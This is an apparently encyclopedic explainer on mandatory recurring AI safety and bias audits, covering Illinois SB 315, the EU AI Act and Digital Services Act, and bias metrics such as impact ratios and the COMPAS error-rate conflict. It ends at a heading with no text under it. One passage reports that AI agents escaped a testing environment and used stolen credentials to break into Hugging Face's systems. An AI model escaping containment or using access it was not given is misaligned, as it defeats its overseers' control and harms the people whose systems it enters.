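# Mandatory recurring safety and bias audits of AI systems, and suspension after repeated failure

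## What a recurring AI audit is

An audit of an artificial intelligence (AI) system is a structured check of the system, or of the organisation behind it, against criteria set down beforehand, and it ends in a written finding. A recurring audit is one the organisation must repeat, usually every year and sometimes also after a major change. New York City has enforced such a rule since 2023 for employers that use software to help choose whom to hire. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Skadden, describes a statute that will require yearly audits of large AI developers from 2028.

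Laws that require recurring AI audits deal with bias or safety. A bias audit compares how a system treats different groups of people, or how well it performs for them. A safety audit checks whether a system can cause physical, financial or large-scale harm, or whether its developer keeps its safety commitments.

Auditing is much older than computers. *Auditing of AI* (Mökander, 2023) traces the word to the Latin *auditus*, a hearing, because Roman officials examined accounts by ear. The modern history starts in 1844, when the British Parliament began to require company directors to give investors audited financial statements. Workplace safety audits grew out of workers' demands for better conditions in the same century. Social scientists later used the word for a kind of field experiment. In one, published in 2004, Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan sent employers fictitious résumés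 under different names, and the white-sounding names drew 50% more callbacks than the black-sounding ones. AI audits borrow from all of these. Two conditions that Mökander treats as essential come from accountancy and safety inspection: the auditor works independently of whoever is being examined, and the standard exists before the audit starts.

### Audit, assessment, evaluation and monitoring

*Guidelines for auditing management systems* (2026), from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), provides terms for describing an audit. The criteria are the requirements. The evidence is records, statements and other information that someone can verify. The auditor compares the evidence with the criteria to produce findings, each of which indicates conformity or nonconformity. The conclusion is the overall outcome after the auditor has considered all the findings. ISO wrote these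 terms for audits of company procedures, but they fit audits of software well enough.

*AI auditing* (2024), an academic survey of the field, counts an independent examination of a named target as an audit only if its aim is accountability, meaning that the result should play some part in a consequential judgement about the technology. Under this definition, running a benchmark would not count as an audit if nobody intended to act on the score.

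An audit differs from an impact assessment, an evaluation and monitoring. An impact assessment is a forecast, which the UK government's *Introduction to AI assurance* (2024) describes as a way to "anticipate the wider effects" of a system on matters such as equality, human rights and the environment. An evaluation is a single test. *Audit Cards* (2025), a proposal for how to report such tests, uses the word for the measurement an auditor runs on a model during an audit. For example, a tester might put 500 questions about dangerous chemicals to a chatbot and count the harmful answers. An audit compares that count with a requirement and records whether the system meets it. Monitoring is continuous measurement, such as a weekly chart of how many men and women a hiring tool recommends. A bad week may be a good reason to start an audit, but it doesn't establish whether the tool meets a requirement.

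These terms are not used consistently. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) uses "assessment" as the umbrella term and treats an audit as one kind of assessment. In the UK government guide, a "conformity assessment" demonstrates that a product meets its requirements before it goes on the market, which makes it much closer to an audit than to a forecast. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) keeps "audit" for technical checks and prefers "assurance" for the wider exercise, partly because "audit" suggests punishment after the fact. Because labels vary, it is safer to classify a document by whether it names a requirement and records whether the system met it.

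### Who audits, and what they examine

Audits also differ in who is responsible for them. ISO calls an internal audit "first-party", meaning that the organisation examines itself or pays someone else to do so. A "second-party" audit comes from someone with an interest in the organisation, typically a customer, such as a bank that sends its own specialists to examine a supplier's credit-scoring software before renewing the contract. A "third-party" audit comes from an independent auditing body or a public authority.

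Internal auditors have close access to the source code and training data, but outsiders trust them least. In *Can AI be Auditable?*, Verma, Padh and Thelisson (2025) attribute this partly to how differently organisations run internal audits and partly to how rarely they share the results.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) reserves the term "third party" for auditors whom the examined organisation has not hired, such as regulators, journalists and non-profits. It calls an outside firm paid by the organisation "external". Legislators tend to use "third party" more loosely. The Illinois statute, for example, has developers retain the "independent third party" that will audit them.

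The other large difference is what the auditor examines. Mökander divides the field into technology-oriented audits, which examine a system's behaviour, and process-oriented audits, which examine a company's procedures. An auditor tests behaviour by giving the system inputs and studying its outputs, sometimes without the company's cooperation or even its knowledge. Auditing procedures involves reading policies and test records and checking how the company trains its staff, assembles its data and decides that a product is ready for release.

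Either kind of audit can mislead on its own. Testing a hiring tool's outputs may show that it favours men, but not why, or whether the company would notice if it happened again. A review of procedures may find excellent paperwork at a company that still sells a tool that favours men. Brundage and colleagues use the term "abstraction error" for a conclusion that is right about the part the auditor examined but wrong about the company's overall risk. They want auditors of the most advanced developers to examine the whole organisation, including systems used only internally, because a model can do harm without reaching a customer. Mökander sees no conflict between the two approaches and would include tests of behaviour in broader audits of procedure.

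### Why one check at launch is not enough

A check at launch covers one version of a system, working on one population, at one task. None of these stays put.

The version changes because providers (the organisations that build or supply AI systems) keep adjusting the model and the software around it. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate audit conclusion can become misleading "within days or weeks". They found that, as of December 2025, outside assessments of the most capable models were one-off, and companies often updated their systems without giving outsiders the access to check again.

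The population an AI system is used on can change while the software stays the same. Suppose a provider tests a hiring tool on applications for warehouse jobs in one city, and a client then advertises in three other cities and through a network for parents returning to work. The scoring rule is the same, but the applications now contain different schools and job titles and more career breaks. The share of each group that the tool recommends may therefore shift a good deal, and no test before the launch could have measured that shift.

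People also find new uses for AI systems, especially general-purpose language models. Mökander mentions a Colombian judge who used material from ChatGPT to justify a verdict in January 2023. Evidence that a chatbot summarises documents well does not show that it is suitable for use in court.

Before launch, a system has no record of real use to examine. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *AI assurance* (2023) notes that audits usually happen once a system is in use, when an auditor can check whether it behaves as its developers intend or claim.

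How often an audit should recur depends on how quickly its subject changes. Brundage and colleagues suggest a deep review once or twice a year for slow-changing areas such as governance and safety culture, an extra review after a new release or a serious incident, and automated monitoring for behaviour that can change daily. They also suggest attaching conditions to every audit conclusion, such as the model version it applies to, and letting the conclusion lapse when a condition no longer holds. A fixed annual date is cruder but much easier to write into a statute and enforce.

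### One hiring tool through a full cycle

In an invented example, a chain of garden centres buys a tool that scores job applications and passes the best ones to a human recruiter. The firm that sells the tool is the provider, and the chain is the deployer, the organisation that uses the system on people. The rules, also invented, require an audit every January.

This audit is scheduled, though a new version of the tool or a series of complaints could also have triggered it. The chain hires outside auditors and gives them a log of last year's 4,000 applications with dates and outcomes, the sex each applicant declared, and the provider's record of software changes, which includes a substantial update on 1 July.

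The auditor measures bias with the impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. To pass, the tool must have a ratio of at least 0.8. This threshold comes from the four-fifths rule, a US rule of thumb that treats a lower ratio as evidence of adverse impact.

| Period | Men passed to recruiter | Women passed to recruiter | Impact ratio for women |
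|---|---|---|---|
| January to June, old version | 200 of 1,000 (20%) | 190 of 1,000 (19%) | 0.95 |
| July to December, new version | 200 of 1,000 (20%) | 140 of 1,000 (14%) | 0.70 |
| Whole year | 400 of 2,000 (20%) | 330 of 2,000 (16.5%) | 0.825 |

The tool clears the pass mark over the whole year, but the version the chain currently uses does not. The audit criteria determine which result counts, so they must be set before anyone sees the data. An auditor who can choose the period afterwards can often decide whether the tool passes. Here the rules specify the version in current use, so the auditor compares its 0.70 with the pass mark of 0.80.

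The auditor writes up a finding of nonconformity, stating the requirement, the evidence and the shortfall. The auditor also writes up a procedural finding, because the provider's own policy requires a bias test before every release and the auditor can find no such test for the July update.

The next step is corrective action, a change that the provider or deployer must make by a deadline. The provider discovers that since July the tool has been giving extra credit for unbroken employment. This disadvantages women more often than men because more of the women in this pool have taken time out to care for children. The provider has until the end of March to remove that credit and start running the test it promised in its policy.

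The re-audit, in July, uses only applications that arrived after the repair. The tool has forwarded 100 of 500 men (20%) and 90 of 500 women (18%), a ratio of 0.90. The auditor also sees a completed bias test for the repaired version and closes both findings. The chain's next regular audit is due in January. If the ratio had been 0.72, the tool would have failed the same requirement twice in a row despite a chance to fix the problem, which would look like persistent failure. With samples this small, chance alone can easily move the ratio by 0.1 in either direction, so either result would be weaker evidence than it seems.

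### Three separate duties

The garden centre chain had a written finding in January that its tool was failing, but kept using the tool until the repair in March. Whether the law allowed this depends on which of three easily confused duties it imposes.

A duty to be audited requires an organisation to have the check done on time and, often, to publish or file the result. A duty to pass makes failing the check a breach. A duty to stop requires the organisation to take the system out of use once it has failed. This may be a suspension, which ends when the system passes a new check, or a withdrawal, which has no set process for reinstatement.

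A law can contain any one of these without the others. New York City's rule is the plainest example of a duty to be audited standing by itself, since the city's own guidance, the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), explains that the law "does not require any specific actions based on the results". (Employers there may not use a tool that has gone more than a year without an audit, but that penalises a missing audit rather than a bad one, and ordinary discrimination law applies either way.)

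Unlike a recurring audit, a conformity assessment need not be repeated on a fixed date, though the product must meet its requirements before it can go on sale. Under the European Union's AI Act, as Cen and Alur describe it, a new assessment is due when someone substantially modifies the system. Sales of an AI system can also be restricted without any audit. Mökander recounts how Clearview AI, a facial recognition company that had collected billions of photographs from social media without consent, accepted a ban on selling its technology to private companies in the United States as part of a legal settlement, not because it had failed an audit.

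There is a serious case for attaching consequences to mandatory audits. *Compliant But Unsatisfactory* (2026), a study of auditing standards for software that interprets DNA evidence, holds that an audit doesn't end with the analysis of performance, and that the organisation must then face consequences or otherwise be held accountable for acting on the result. It also warns of "audit washing", in which the mere fact of an audit lends credibility to a system that does not work properly. An audit requirement without consequences would do little to prevent this.

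But a duty to stop makes the quality of the measurements and auditing matter far more. If a product can be shut down for a ratio of 0.79 but not for 0.81, people have reason to dispute the choice of measure, the sample size and who pays the auditor. The question is whether a law should combine the three duties, so that an AI system that repeatedly fails the same requirement must stop until it passes, and how good the measurements and auditors would have to be for such a rule to be fair.

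## Who must be audited, and how often

Every law that requires AI audits must specify which systems or companies it covers and what triggers the next audit. Both choices leave gaps. These matter more when failing an audit has consequences, because systems outside the law avoid those consequences.

### Where laws draw the line

Existing laws determine who is covered based on the size of the model and its developer, the kind of decision the system influences, or how many people use it.

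The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* bases its audit requirement on the size of the model and of the developer. It applies to "frontier models", meaning general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, counting both the original training run and any later fine-tuning. Only a "large frontier developer" must have audits, meaning a company that has trained or started to train such a model and that, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

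These thresholds are useful because a regulator can apply them without first deciding how dangerous a model is. But computing power is a rough measure of what a model can do, and it gets rougher as training becomes more efficient. The Illinois statute covers a developer with enough revenue if it has at least one model above the computing threshold, but the safety framework it must then write need only apply to its models above that threshold. A very capable model trained with less computing power could therefore escape the audit. The revenue test leaves another gap, because a start-up with a very large model and small sales must publish transparency reports but doesn't need an auditor.

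New York City's hiring rule covers systems according to the type of decision involved, and so does most of the European Union's AI Act, which lists "high-risk" uses such as recruitment and credit scoring. This approach includes technically simple software that can turn away thousands of people. Its weakness is that the classification depends on the system's purpose, which the provider has a large say in defining. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, defines "intended purpose" as the use "intended by the provider", as set out in its instructions, advertising and technical documents. If a shop manager uses a general-purpose chatbot to rank CVs, those documents may not mention that use. The Act can treat whoever repurposes a system in this way as its new provider, but that only helps if somebody discovers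 the new use.

The EU's Digital Services Act places its heaviest duties on online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. A user threshold makes sense for harms that grow with the audience, such as those from a recommendation algorithm that promotes dangerous videos. It would be a poor way to choose which forensic software to audit, because a program that interprets DNA evidence may affect few defendants but help send each of them to prison.

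### What sets off the next audit

An audit on fixed dates is easy to enforce, but it misses what happens between them. In the garden centre example, the faulty update arrived on 1 July and the audit took place in January. In those six months the tool passed 140 women to a recruiter; at its old selection rate of 19%, it would have passed 190. An audit two months after the update could have caught the problem when the shortfall was about 17 women rather than 50, though the auditor would have had only a third as much data. A fixed date also lets the provider prepare for the audit or delay a risky update until afterwards.

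The alternative is to require a new check when the system changes. The AI Act does this for a "substantial modification". Osborne Clarke's text defines this as a change that the provider did not plan for in the original assessment and that either affects compliance with the Act's requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. Providers therefore don't need a new assessment for every routine patch, but a series of small updates may add up to a different system even if none of them is substantial. If the garden centre chain starts hiring in three new cities, the applicants change but the software does not, so no new check is required.

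An incident can also trigger an audit. The Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Calls on Congress to Protect Americans* (September 2026) recounted one from that summer. On 16 July, Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI models, reported an attack by an unknown party. Within a week, OpenAI admitted that its AI agents were responsible. They had escaped a testing environment and used stolen credentials to get into Hugging Face's systems. If audits took place only every January, an auditor might not have looked at this for six months.

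Whether an incident rule would do better depends on its definition of an incident. Illinois requires developers to report a list of "critical safety incidents", which probably would not cover the Hugging Face attack. Loss of control of a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. Deception counts only if the model uses it to subvert its own developer's controls, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, and in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. The AI Act's "serious incident" is broader and includes serious harm to property and breaches of laws protecting fundamental rights.

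Audits triggered by incidents work better for safety than for bias. A hacked company usually finds out eventually, but a rejected job applicant sees only their own rejection and cannot tell that the hiring tool turned away women more often than men. Detecting that bias requires collecting and comparing outcomes across applicants, as a scheduled bias audit does.

Continuous monitoring covers the time between audits, but only tracks what the provider chose to measure. A dashboard of crashes and response times won't show that the selection rate for women is falling. The provider also usually runs the monitoring itself. Monitoring is most useful for triggering audits. For instance, a rule could require the provider to call in an auditor when a monitored ratio stays below some level for two months. Scheduled audits would still be necessary to check that the provider is measuring the right things.

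### What Illinois will require from 2028

Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois statute, SB 315, on 6 July 2026. California and New York already had similar laws for the same class of developers. The main difference is the audit, according to Skadden's comparison.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths or serious injuries that make a risk "catastrophic" | More than 50 | 100 | More than 50 |
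| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Yearly independent audit | None | None | From 2028 |

In Illinois, a risk also counts as catastrophic if it could cause more than $1 billion in damage. The harm must come from a single incident in which a model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carries out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades human control.

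The text that the Illinois General Assembly passed calls for an audit of "compliance with the requirements of this Section", meaning Section 10. Law firms describe the audit's scope in different ways, none of which quite matches the text. DLA Piper (2026) describes audits of AI models, Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* describes auditors examining "model risks and mitigations", and Skadden describes them checking compliance with the whole Act.

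Section 10 requires a large developer to write, publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The framework must describe how the developer decides that a model's capabilities have become dangerous, what it does in response, how it protects unreleased models from theft, and how it handles risks from models it uses internally. The developer must also provide a transparency report with each new or substantially modified model, and send the state a summary of the risks from internal use every three months unless it sets another reasonable schedule. Section 10 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

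The audit is mostly procedural: the auditor checks whether the company has the required documents and follows them. AP's *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* summarised the bill the same way before it became law. The statute does not require the auditor to test any model, and it sets no limit on how dangerous a model may be, since each developer defines its own thresholds. A company that follows a lax framework could therefore get a better report than one that breaks a demanding framework. This is a serious weakness if the aim is to find dangerous models, and it gives developers some reason to promise less.

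The rules on reporting incidents and protecting whistleblowers are in other sections, so the audit does not directly cover them. An auditor would probably still look at incidents, because the framework has to explain how the company identifies and responds to them.

The auditor's report must state whether the developer has "substantially complied". If there are material deviations, the report must describe and explain them and include any recommendations for improvement. It must also assess the developer's internal controls in detail, including whether the senior staff responsible have real authority. To let outsiders judge the audit itself, the report must state who took part, how the auditor managed conflicts of interest, and what methods and information were used, and the lead auditor must sign it.

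The developer must publish a copy of the report and a summary on its website within 30 days of receiving the report. It may redact what is necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. The state's emergency management agency and attorney general also receive the redacted copy, and the developer may keep its redactions even when they ask for access. The developer must retain an unredacted copy while the model is deployed and for five years afterwards.

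The Act gives no official the power to suspend a model because of an adverse audit report, sets no deadline for corrective action and requires no re-audit before the next annual one. The attorney general can sue a developer for a fine. The maximum is $1 million the first time a developer breaks the law and $3 million each time after that. Missing the audit or failing to publish the report is a violation. An adverse finding is not itself a violation, but the conduct behind it may be, because a developer can be fined for breaking its own framework. For the smallest companies the audit rule covers, those with $500 million in annual revenue, a $3 million fine is 0.6% of a year's revenue.

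In Illinois, a missing disclosure statement has a stronger effect on paper than a bad audit. From January 2027, a large frontier developer may develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state only if it has a current disclosure statement, which lists details such as its addresses, owners and contacts, and has paid a fee. The specific penalty for violating this rule is $1,000 a day, or $365,000 for a full year, plus any unpaid fees.

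The annual audit timetable is also loose. A developer must retain an auditor every year starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after it first qualifies as a large developer, whichever is later, but the statute sets no deadline for finishing the audit. A new model triggers a transparency report and a critical incident triggers a notice to the state, but neither brings the next audit forward.

### Yearly audits for platforms, but not for most AI systems, in Europe

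Article 37 of the EU's Digital Services Act already requires very large online platforms and search engines to undergo yearly independent audits at their own expense. The auditor checks whether the platform has met its duties under the Act, which include assessing the risks its service creates and taking reasonable steps to reduce them. Those risks can come from AI, such as the algorithms that choose what each user sees. The platform must redo its risk assessment every year and before it launches a feature likely to have a critical impact on the risks.

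The auditor's opinion is positive, positive with comments, or negative. Unless it is fully positive, the auditor must recommend specific measures and a timetable. The platform then has a month to report how it will carry them out, or to justify refusing and say what it will do instead. This is closer to a cycle of finding and fixing problems than anything in the Illinois statute, but a negative opinion does not by itself take a platform or its algorithms offline.

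These audits also help enforce the AI Act. The preamble to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amends the Act, describes them as part of the "first point of entry" for assessing AI built into a very large platform or search engine. A chatbot inside a major search engine can therefore be subject to a yearly independent audit that is not required for a stand-alone hiring tool, even though the AI Act classes the hiring tool as high-risk.

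The hiring tool will need a conformity assessment before it goes on the market. For most of the listed high-risk uses, the provider does this itself. Under the same regulation, biometric systems are currently the only ones on the list for which outside assessment bodies have a role. When such a body issues a certificate, the certificate expires after a few years and the body periodically audits the provider's quality management. Neither check applies to a provider that assesses its own hiring tool. Article 43, as reproduced in Springlex, an unofficial online edition of the Act, requires the provider to repeat the assessment after a substantial modification. Without one, the first assessment can stand indefinitely.

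Between assessments, the Act relies on post-market monitoring. Providers must collect and review experience from the use of their systems to identify any need for immediate corrective or preventive action. The European Commission had been due to impose a standard template for monitoring plans, but the 2026 regulation instead gives it until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance with a voluntary template. EU authorities can order a non-compliant system off the market through a separate procedure that does not depend on a failed recurring audit.

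None of these high-risk duties applies yet. They were due to apply to the listed uses, which include hiring, on 2 August 2026, but the regulation postponed them to 2 December 2027. For AI used as a safety component in products such as medical devices, the new date is 2 August 2028. The EU said it postponed the duties because the technical standards were late and member states had been slow to set up the authorities and assessment arrangements.

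The exemption for older systems may matter more than the delay. A high-risk system already on the market when the duties begin is exempt until its design changes significantly, and the provider can keep selling copies of the same model. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A private employer could buy a hiring tool launched in November 2027 and use it for years without any conformity assessment. The exemption spares providers from revisiting old products, but it also gives them a reason to avoid significantly changing a flawed design.

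### Colorado's repeal and the proposals still pending

Colorado nearly required recurring checks on a much wider range of systems than Illinois. Its 2024 AI law covered systems that play a substantial part in consequential decisions on matters such as jobs, housing, credit and health care. Deployers would have had to complete an impact assessment, including a check for discrimination, every year and within 90 days of an intentional and substantial modification. These assessments were not audits in the sense used here, because deployers could do them without an independent auditor. The legislature delayed the law and then, in May 2026, repealed the assessment requirement before it took effect.

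The repeal fits a wider pattern. AP reported in June 2026 that state lawmakers had stepped back from broad attempts to regulate AI, including efforts to hold developers accountable for bias, after governors vetoed or otherwise blocked them as too onerous. The Illinois audit bill, which covers only catastrophic risk and a few rich companies, passed almost unanimously. Legislators are more willing to vote for audits of a few developers than for audits of every landlord and employer that uses a scoring tool, even though far more people encounter those tools.

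In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed California's SB 1047, which would have required yearly third-party audits of developers of the largest models. The law California adopted the following year does not require such audits. The state's legislators have also considered a public registry of AI auditors. In New York, a state Senate bill, the New York AI Act, would require recurring independent audits of high-risk systems and cover far more than New York City's rule for hiring tools.

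A bipartisan House draft from June 2026, covered in Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*, would require large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks. It would also bar states for three years from making or enforcing laws that target the development of AI models, which could block the Illinois audit before many reports had appeared. AP described "withering criticism" of the draft from key members of both parties. In September, 26 attorneys general asked Congress instead for federal oversight of safety testing and continued oversight by the states.

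The Illinois statute allows a federal audit to replace the state audit if state officials designate a federal law as an alternative way to comply. To qualify, the federal law must require independent audits at least substantially equivalent to those in Illinois and have comparable rules on incident reporting.

Another bipartisan bill, introduced after the Hugging Face attack, would not require an audit. It would let the Department of Homeland Security order the shutdown of AI systems it deems capable of causing catastrophic harm, according to Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems*. Because the decision would depend on what a system could do, the department could shut down a model that had passed every audit.

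## How bias is measured

Auditors can measure bias in several reasonable ways, and the same tool can do well on one measure and badly on another.

### Selection rates and the impact ratio

The simplest calculation requires knowing each applicant's group and whether the tool selected them. A group's selection rate is the number of its members the tool selected divided by the number who applied. New York City's definition, quoted in *10 Ways NYC AI Discrimination Rules May Affect Employers* (Mufson, Moss and Lamm, 2023), also covers people "assigned a classification" by the tool, so a label such as "strong match" can count as selection.

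The impact ratio is each group's selection rate divided by the highest group's rate. *Auditing the Audits*, by Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, gives an example in which 100 men and 100 women apply and the tool advances 50 men and 40 women. The selection rates are 50% and 40%, so the men's impact ratio is 0.5 ÷ 0.5 = 1 and the women's is 0.4 ÷ 0.5 = 0.8. This tool just satisfies the four-fifths rule. If it had advanced 39 women, their ratio would have been 0.78, below the rule's 0.8 threshold.

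The comparison is always with the group that has the highest selection rate, so a very small group can distort the other groups' ratios. Suppose four people in a third category also apply and three are selected. Their selection rate is 75%, so the men's ratio drops to 0.67 and the women's to 0.53, although the tool has treated men and women exactly as before. Auditors in New York have disagreed about which groups can serve as the comparison, so some published ratios are above 1, which the definition doesn't allow.

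A ratio also doesn't show the size of the gap between selection rates. Rates of 50% and 40% give a ratio of 0.8, and so do 5% and 4%, but the gap is ten people in every hundred in the first case and one in the second. The rule compares selection rates, not rejection rates, so a tool that selects 98% of men and 90% of women passes easily with a ratio of 0.92, even though it rejects women at five times the rate it rejects men.

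The impact ratio has a great practical advantage: auditors can calculate it without knowing who would have been good at the job. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025) make this point in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, drawing on experience at Eticas, a company that sells bias audits. They also warn that equal ratios don't show that a tool judges people accurately. With enough applicants, a tool that picked people at random would usually score close to 1. The ratio also covers only one step in hiring, so it may show who got a high ranking but not who got the job after the interviews.

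The four-fifths rule comes from federal guidelines that the US government now wants to scrap. According to the Department of Justice's *Justice Department Concludes EEOC Disparate Impact Guidelines Violate Constitution*, the guidelines pressured employers to discriminate by race, because employers could be liable for unequal outcomes whatever their intent. The department's opinion, issued on 9 June 2026, doesn't have the force of law, so employers can still be liable, according to Crowell & Moring's *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026). The National Law Review reported that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal law on job discrimination, planned to rescind parts of the guidelines in November 2026, with effect from January 2027.

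New York's audits don't depend on those guidelines, because the city's own rule defines the impact ratio. But the rule takes its race and sex categories from a form that large employers file with the federal government every year. In July the EEOC (2026) proposed to abolish that form, so the city may have to write its own list of categories.

### Tools that give scores

Many hiring tools score each applicant, say from 0 to 100, rather than selecting anyone, and a recruiter decides how far down the list to read. For these tools, New York's rule uses the median score, the middle one when all the applicants are ranked.

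Inside Privacy's *NYC Artificial Intelligence Rule to Take Effect July 5, 2023* explains how an auditor calculates each group's impact ratio. The auditor finds the median score for the whole sample, then the share of each group that scored above it, called the group's scoring rate. A group's impact ratio is its scoring rate divided by the highest scoring rate of any group. If 55 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women score above the median, the women's ratio is 45 ÷ 55, or 0.82.

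This amounts to assuming that the employer takes the top half of the applicants, which few employers do. Filippi, Zannone and colleagues (2023), in *Local Law 144*, use invented data to show how much this assumption can conceal. In one example, two groups have bell-shaped scores with an average of 50, but group A's scores cluster near the middle (standard deviation 6) and group B's are more spread out (standard deviation 14). The results at different cut-offs are as follows.

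| Employer's cut-off | Group A above it | Group B above it | Lower rate ÷ higher rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 95% | 76% | 0.80 |
| 50 (the median) | 50% | 50% | 1.00 |
| 60 | 5% | 24% | 0.20 |

In one example, an audit at the median would report perfect equality between groups A and B. But an employer who interviewed everyone who scored above 60 would take people from group B five times as often as people from group A, and an employer with a cut-off of 40 would favour group A. In another example, the lower halves of the two groups match and the upper halves don't, so all the bias affects the strongest candidates, and the median measure again misses it.

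One counterexample proves that a ratio of 1 at the median doesn't guarantee equal treatment, but it doesn't show how often the problem arises. Filippi and colleagues, who worked for the audit company Holistic AI, therefore also examined scores for 77,460 real candidates from a recruitment company. The company had trained ten models and selected candidates who scored above 50 out of 100. The researchers checked each model for sex and for ethnicity, making 20 comparisons. In four of them, at least one group's ratio was on one side of 0.8 when calculated at the median and on the other side when calculated at the company's cut-off.

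In three of the four disagreements, the median measure missed a shortfall. One model had a ratio of 0.85 at the median for candidates of two or more ethnicities, but 0.75 at the real cut-off. In another case the ratios were nearly equal, at 0.800 for the median and 0.786 for the real cut-off. In the fourth disagreement, the audit would have raised a false alarm, because Asian candidates had a ratio just under 0.80 at the median but 0.91 at the real cut-off. Sixteen agreements out of 20 is respectable for a first look, but not good enough if the result can take a product out of use, especially since this company's cut-off was in the middle of the scale, where the median should work best.

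An earlier draft of the New York rule compared average scores, which Filippi and colleagues found even worse. They suggest two replacements: the average impact ratio over every possible cut-off, and the share of cut-offs at which the ratio is at least 0.8. For the candidates of two or more ethnicities, the average was 0.83 and the share was 65%. These measures are most useful when a provider sells one tool to many employers with different cut-offs. If the auditor knows the employer's cut-off, it is simpler and better to calculate the ratio there, as Filippi and colleagues say.

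### Measures of error

To measure the tool's errors, which selection rates don't show, an auditor needs to know what happened afterwards, such as whether a borrower repaid a loan or a defendant committed another crime. The best-known dispute about error measures concerns COMPAS, a program that scores criminal defendants on how likely they are to reoffend.

The false positive rate is the share of people who did not reoffend but whom the program had labelled high risk. The false negative rate is the share of people who did reoffend but whom it had labelled low risk. Both rates are calculated among people with the same outcome, whereas calibration is checked among people with the same score. A score is calibrated by group if those people reoffend at the same rate whichever group they belong to. Predictive parity, a narrower version, requires only that a high-risk label be correct equally often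 in each group.

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, analysed records that the news organisation ProPublica had collected on 6,150 black and white defendants in Broward County, Florida. ProPublica had found that black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to have a high-risk label from COMPAS. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, replied that a high-risk label was about equally accurate for both groups. Chouldechova confirmed both findings and showed that they were connected.

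### Why the measures conflict

The invented example below illustrates the connection. A program labels each person high-risk or low-risk, and the labels are perfectly calibrated. In both groups, 70% of people labeled high-risk reoffend, as do 20% of those labeled low-risk. The only difference between the groups is that half of group A reoffends, compared with 40% of group B.

| | Group A | Group B |
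|---|---|---|
| People | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Reoffended | 500 (50%) | 400 (40%) |
| High-risk labels | 600, of whom 420 reoffended (70%) | 400, of whom 280 reoffended (70%) |
| Low-risk labels | 400, of whom 80 reoffended (20%) | 600, of whom 120 reoffended (20%) |
| False positive rate | 180 of 500 (36%) | 120 of 600 (20%) |
| False negative rate | 80 of 500 (16%) | 120 of 400 (30%) |

Because more of group A reoffends, a calibrated program must give the high-risk label to more people in that group. Three in ten of those labels are wrong in each group, so group A gets more false positives (180 against 120). It also has fewer people who did not reoffend, so its false positive rate is higher. Group A has fewer false negatives and more people who reoffended, so its false negative rate is lower.

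Suppose someone tries to fix this by moving people in group A from high risk to low risk until the false positive rate falls to 20%. Nobody can identify in advance which high-risk labels are wrong, so for every three false positives moved, seven people who will reoffend are moved too. Reaching 20% requires moving about 267 people. After that, 40% of the people in group A with a low-risk label reoffend, twice the share in group B, so the label no longer means the same thing for both groups. Group A's false negative rate also rises to 53%.

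Chouldechova puts the connection into one equation. Write FPR and FNR for the false positive and false negative rates, p for the share of a group that reoffends (its base rate), and PPV for the share of high-risk labels that prove right. Then:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

If two groups have the same positive predictive value (PPV) but different base rates, their false positive rates and false negative rates can't both match. In the Broward County data, the base rates were 51% for black defendants and 39% for white defendants, which correspond to odds of about 1.04 and 0.64. Even with equal PPVs and equal false negative rates, the false positive rate for black defendants would have been about 1.6 times as high. This accounts for a large part of the gap ProPublica found. Some critics said ProPublica had counted people as high risk at too low a score, but Chouldechova found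 that a substantial gap remained at the higher cut-off they preferred.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, prove a more general result for scores with any number of levels. They consider three conditions: calibration within each group, equal average scores across groups for people who turn out to be positive cases (here, reoffenders), and equal average scores across groups for those who turn out to be negative cases. All three can hold together only if the groups have the same base rate or prediction is perfect. They can hold approximately only if the base rates are close or prediction is close to perfect. The proof applies whether human judges or software produce the scores.

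The base rates themselves are open to dispute because the Broward County figures come from official records. If the police are quicker to arrest members of the group with the higher rate for the same behaviour, the true difference is smaller than 51% against 39%. This is a good reason to distrust a claim that a score is calibrated, but it doesn't remove the conflict, since the arithmetic applies to whatever outcome the auditor uses.

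An audit law therefore has to choose between calibration and equal error rates. If it required both, every imperfect tool would fail wherever base rates differed, and no repair could make it pass. The perfectly calibrated program in the table would also fail the four-fifths rule, because it gives the favourable low-risk label to 40% of group A and 60% of group B, an impact ratio of 0.67.

The sensible measure of bias depends on how the decision affects people. Chouldechova shows that when a high-risk label leads to a longer sentence, unequal false positive rates mean harsher treatment for members of one group who would not have reoffended. She considers equal selection rates well suited to hiring or university admissions but hard to justify for predicting crime. In hiring, an employer learns how well its recruits perform but never how well the rejected applicants would have done, so it can't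 calculate the false negative rate. This practical limit makes the impact ratio more attractive as a legal test for hiring tools than it would be on its merits.

### Changing only the name

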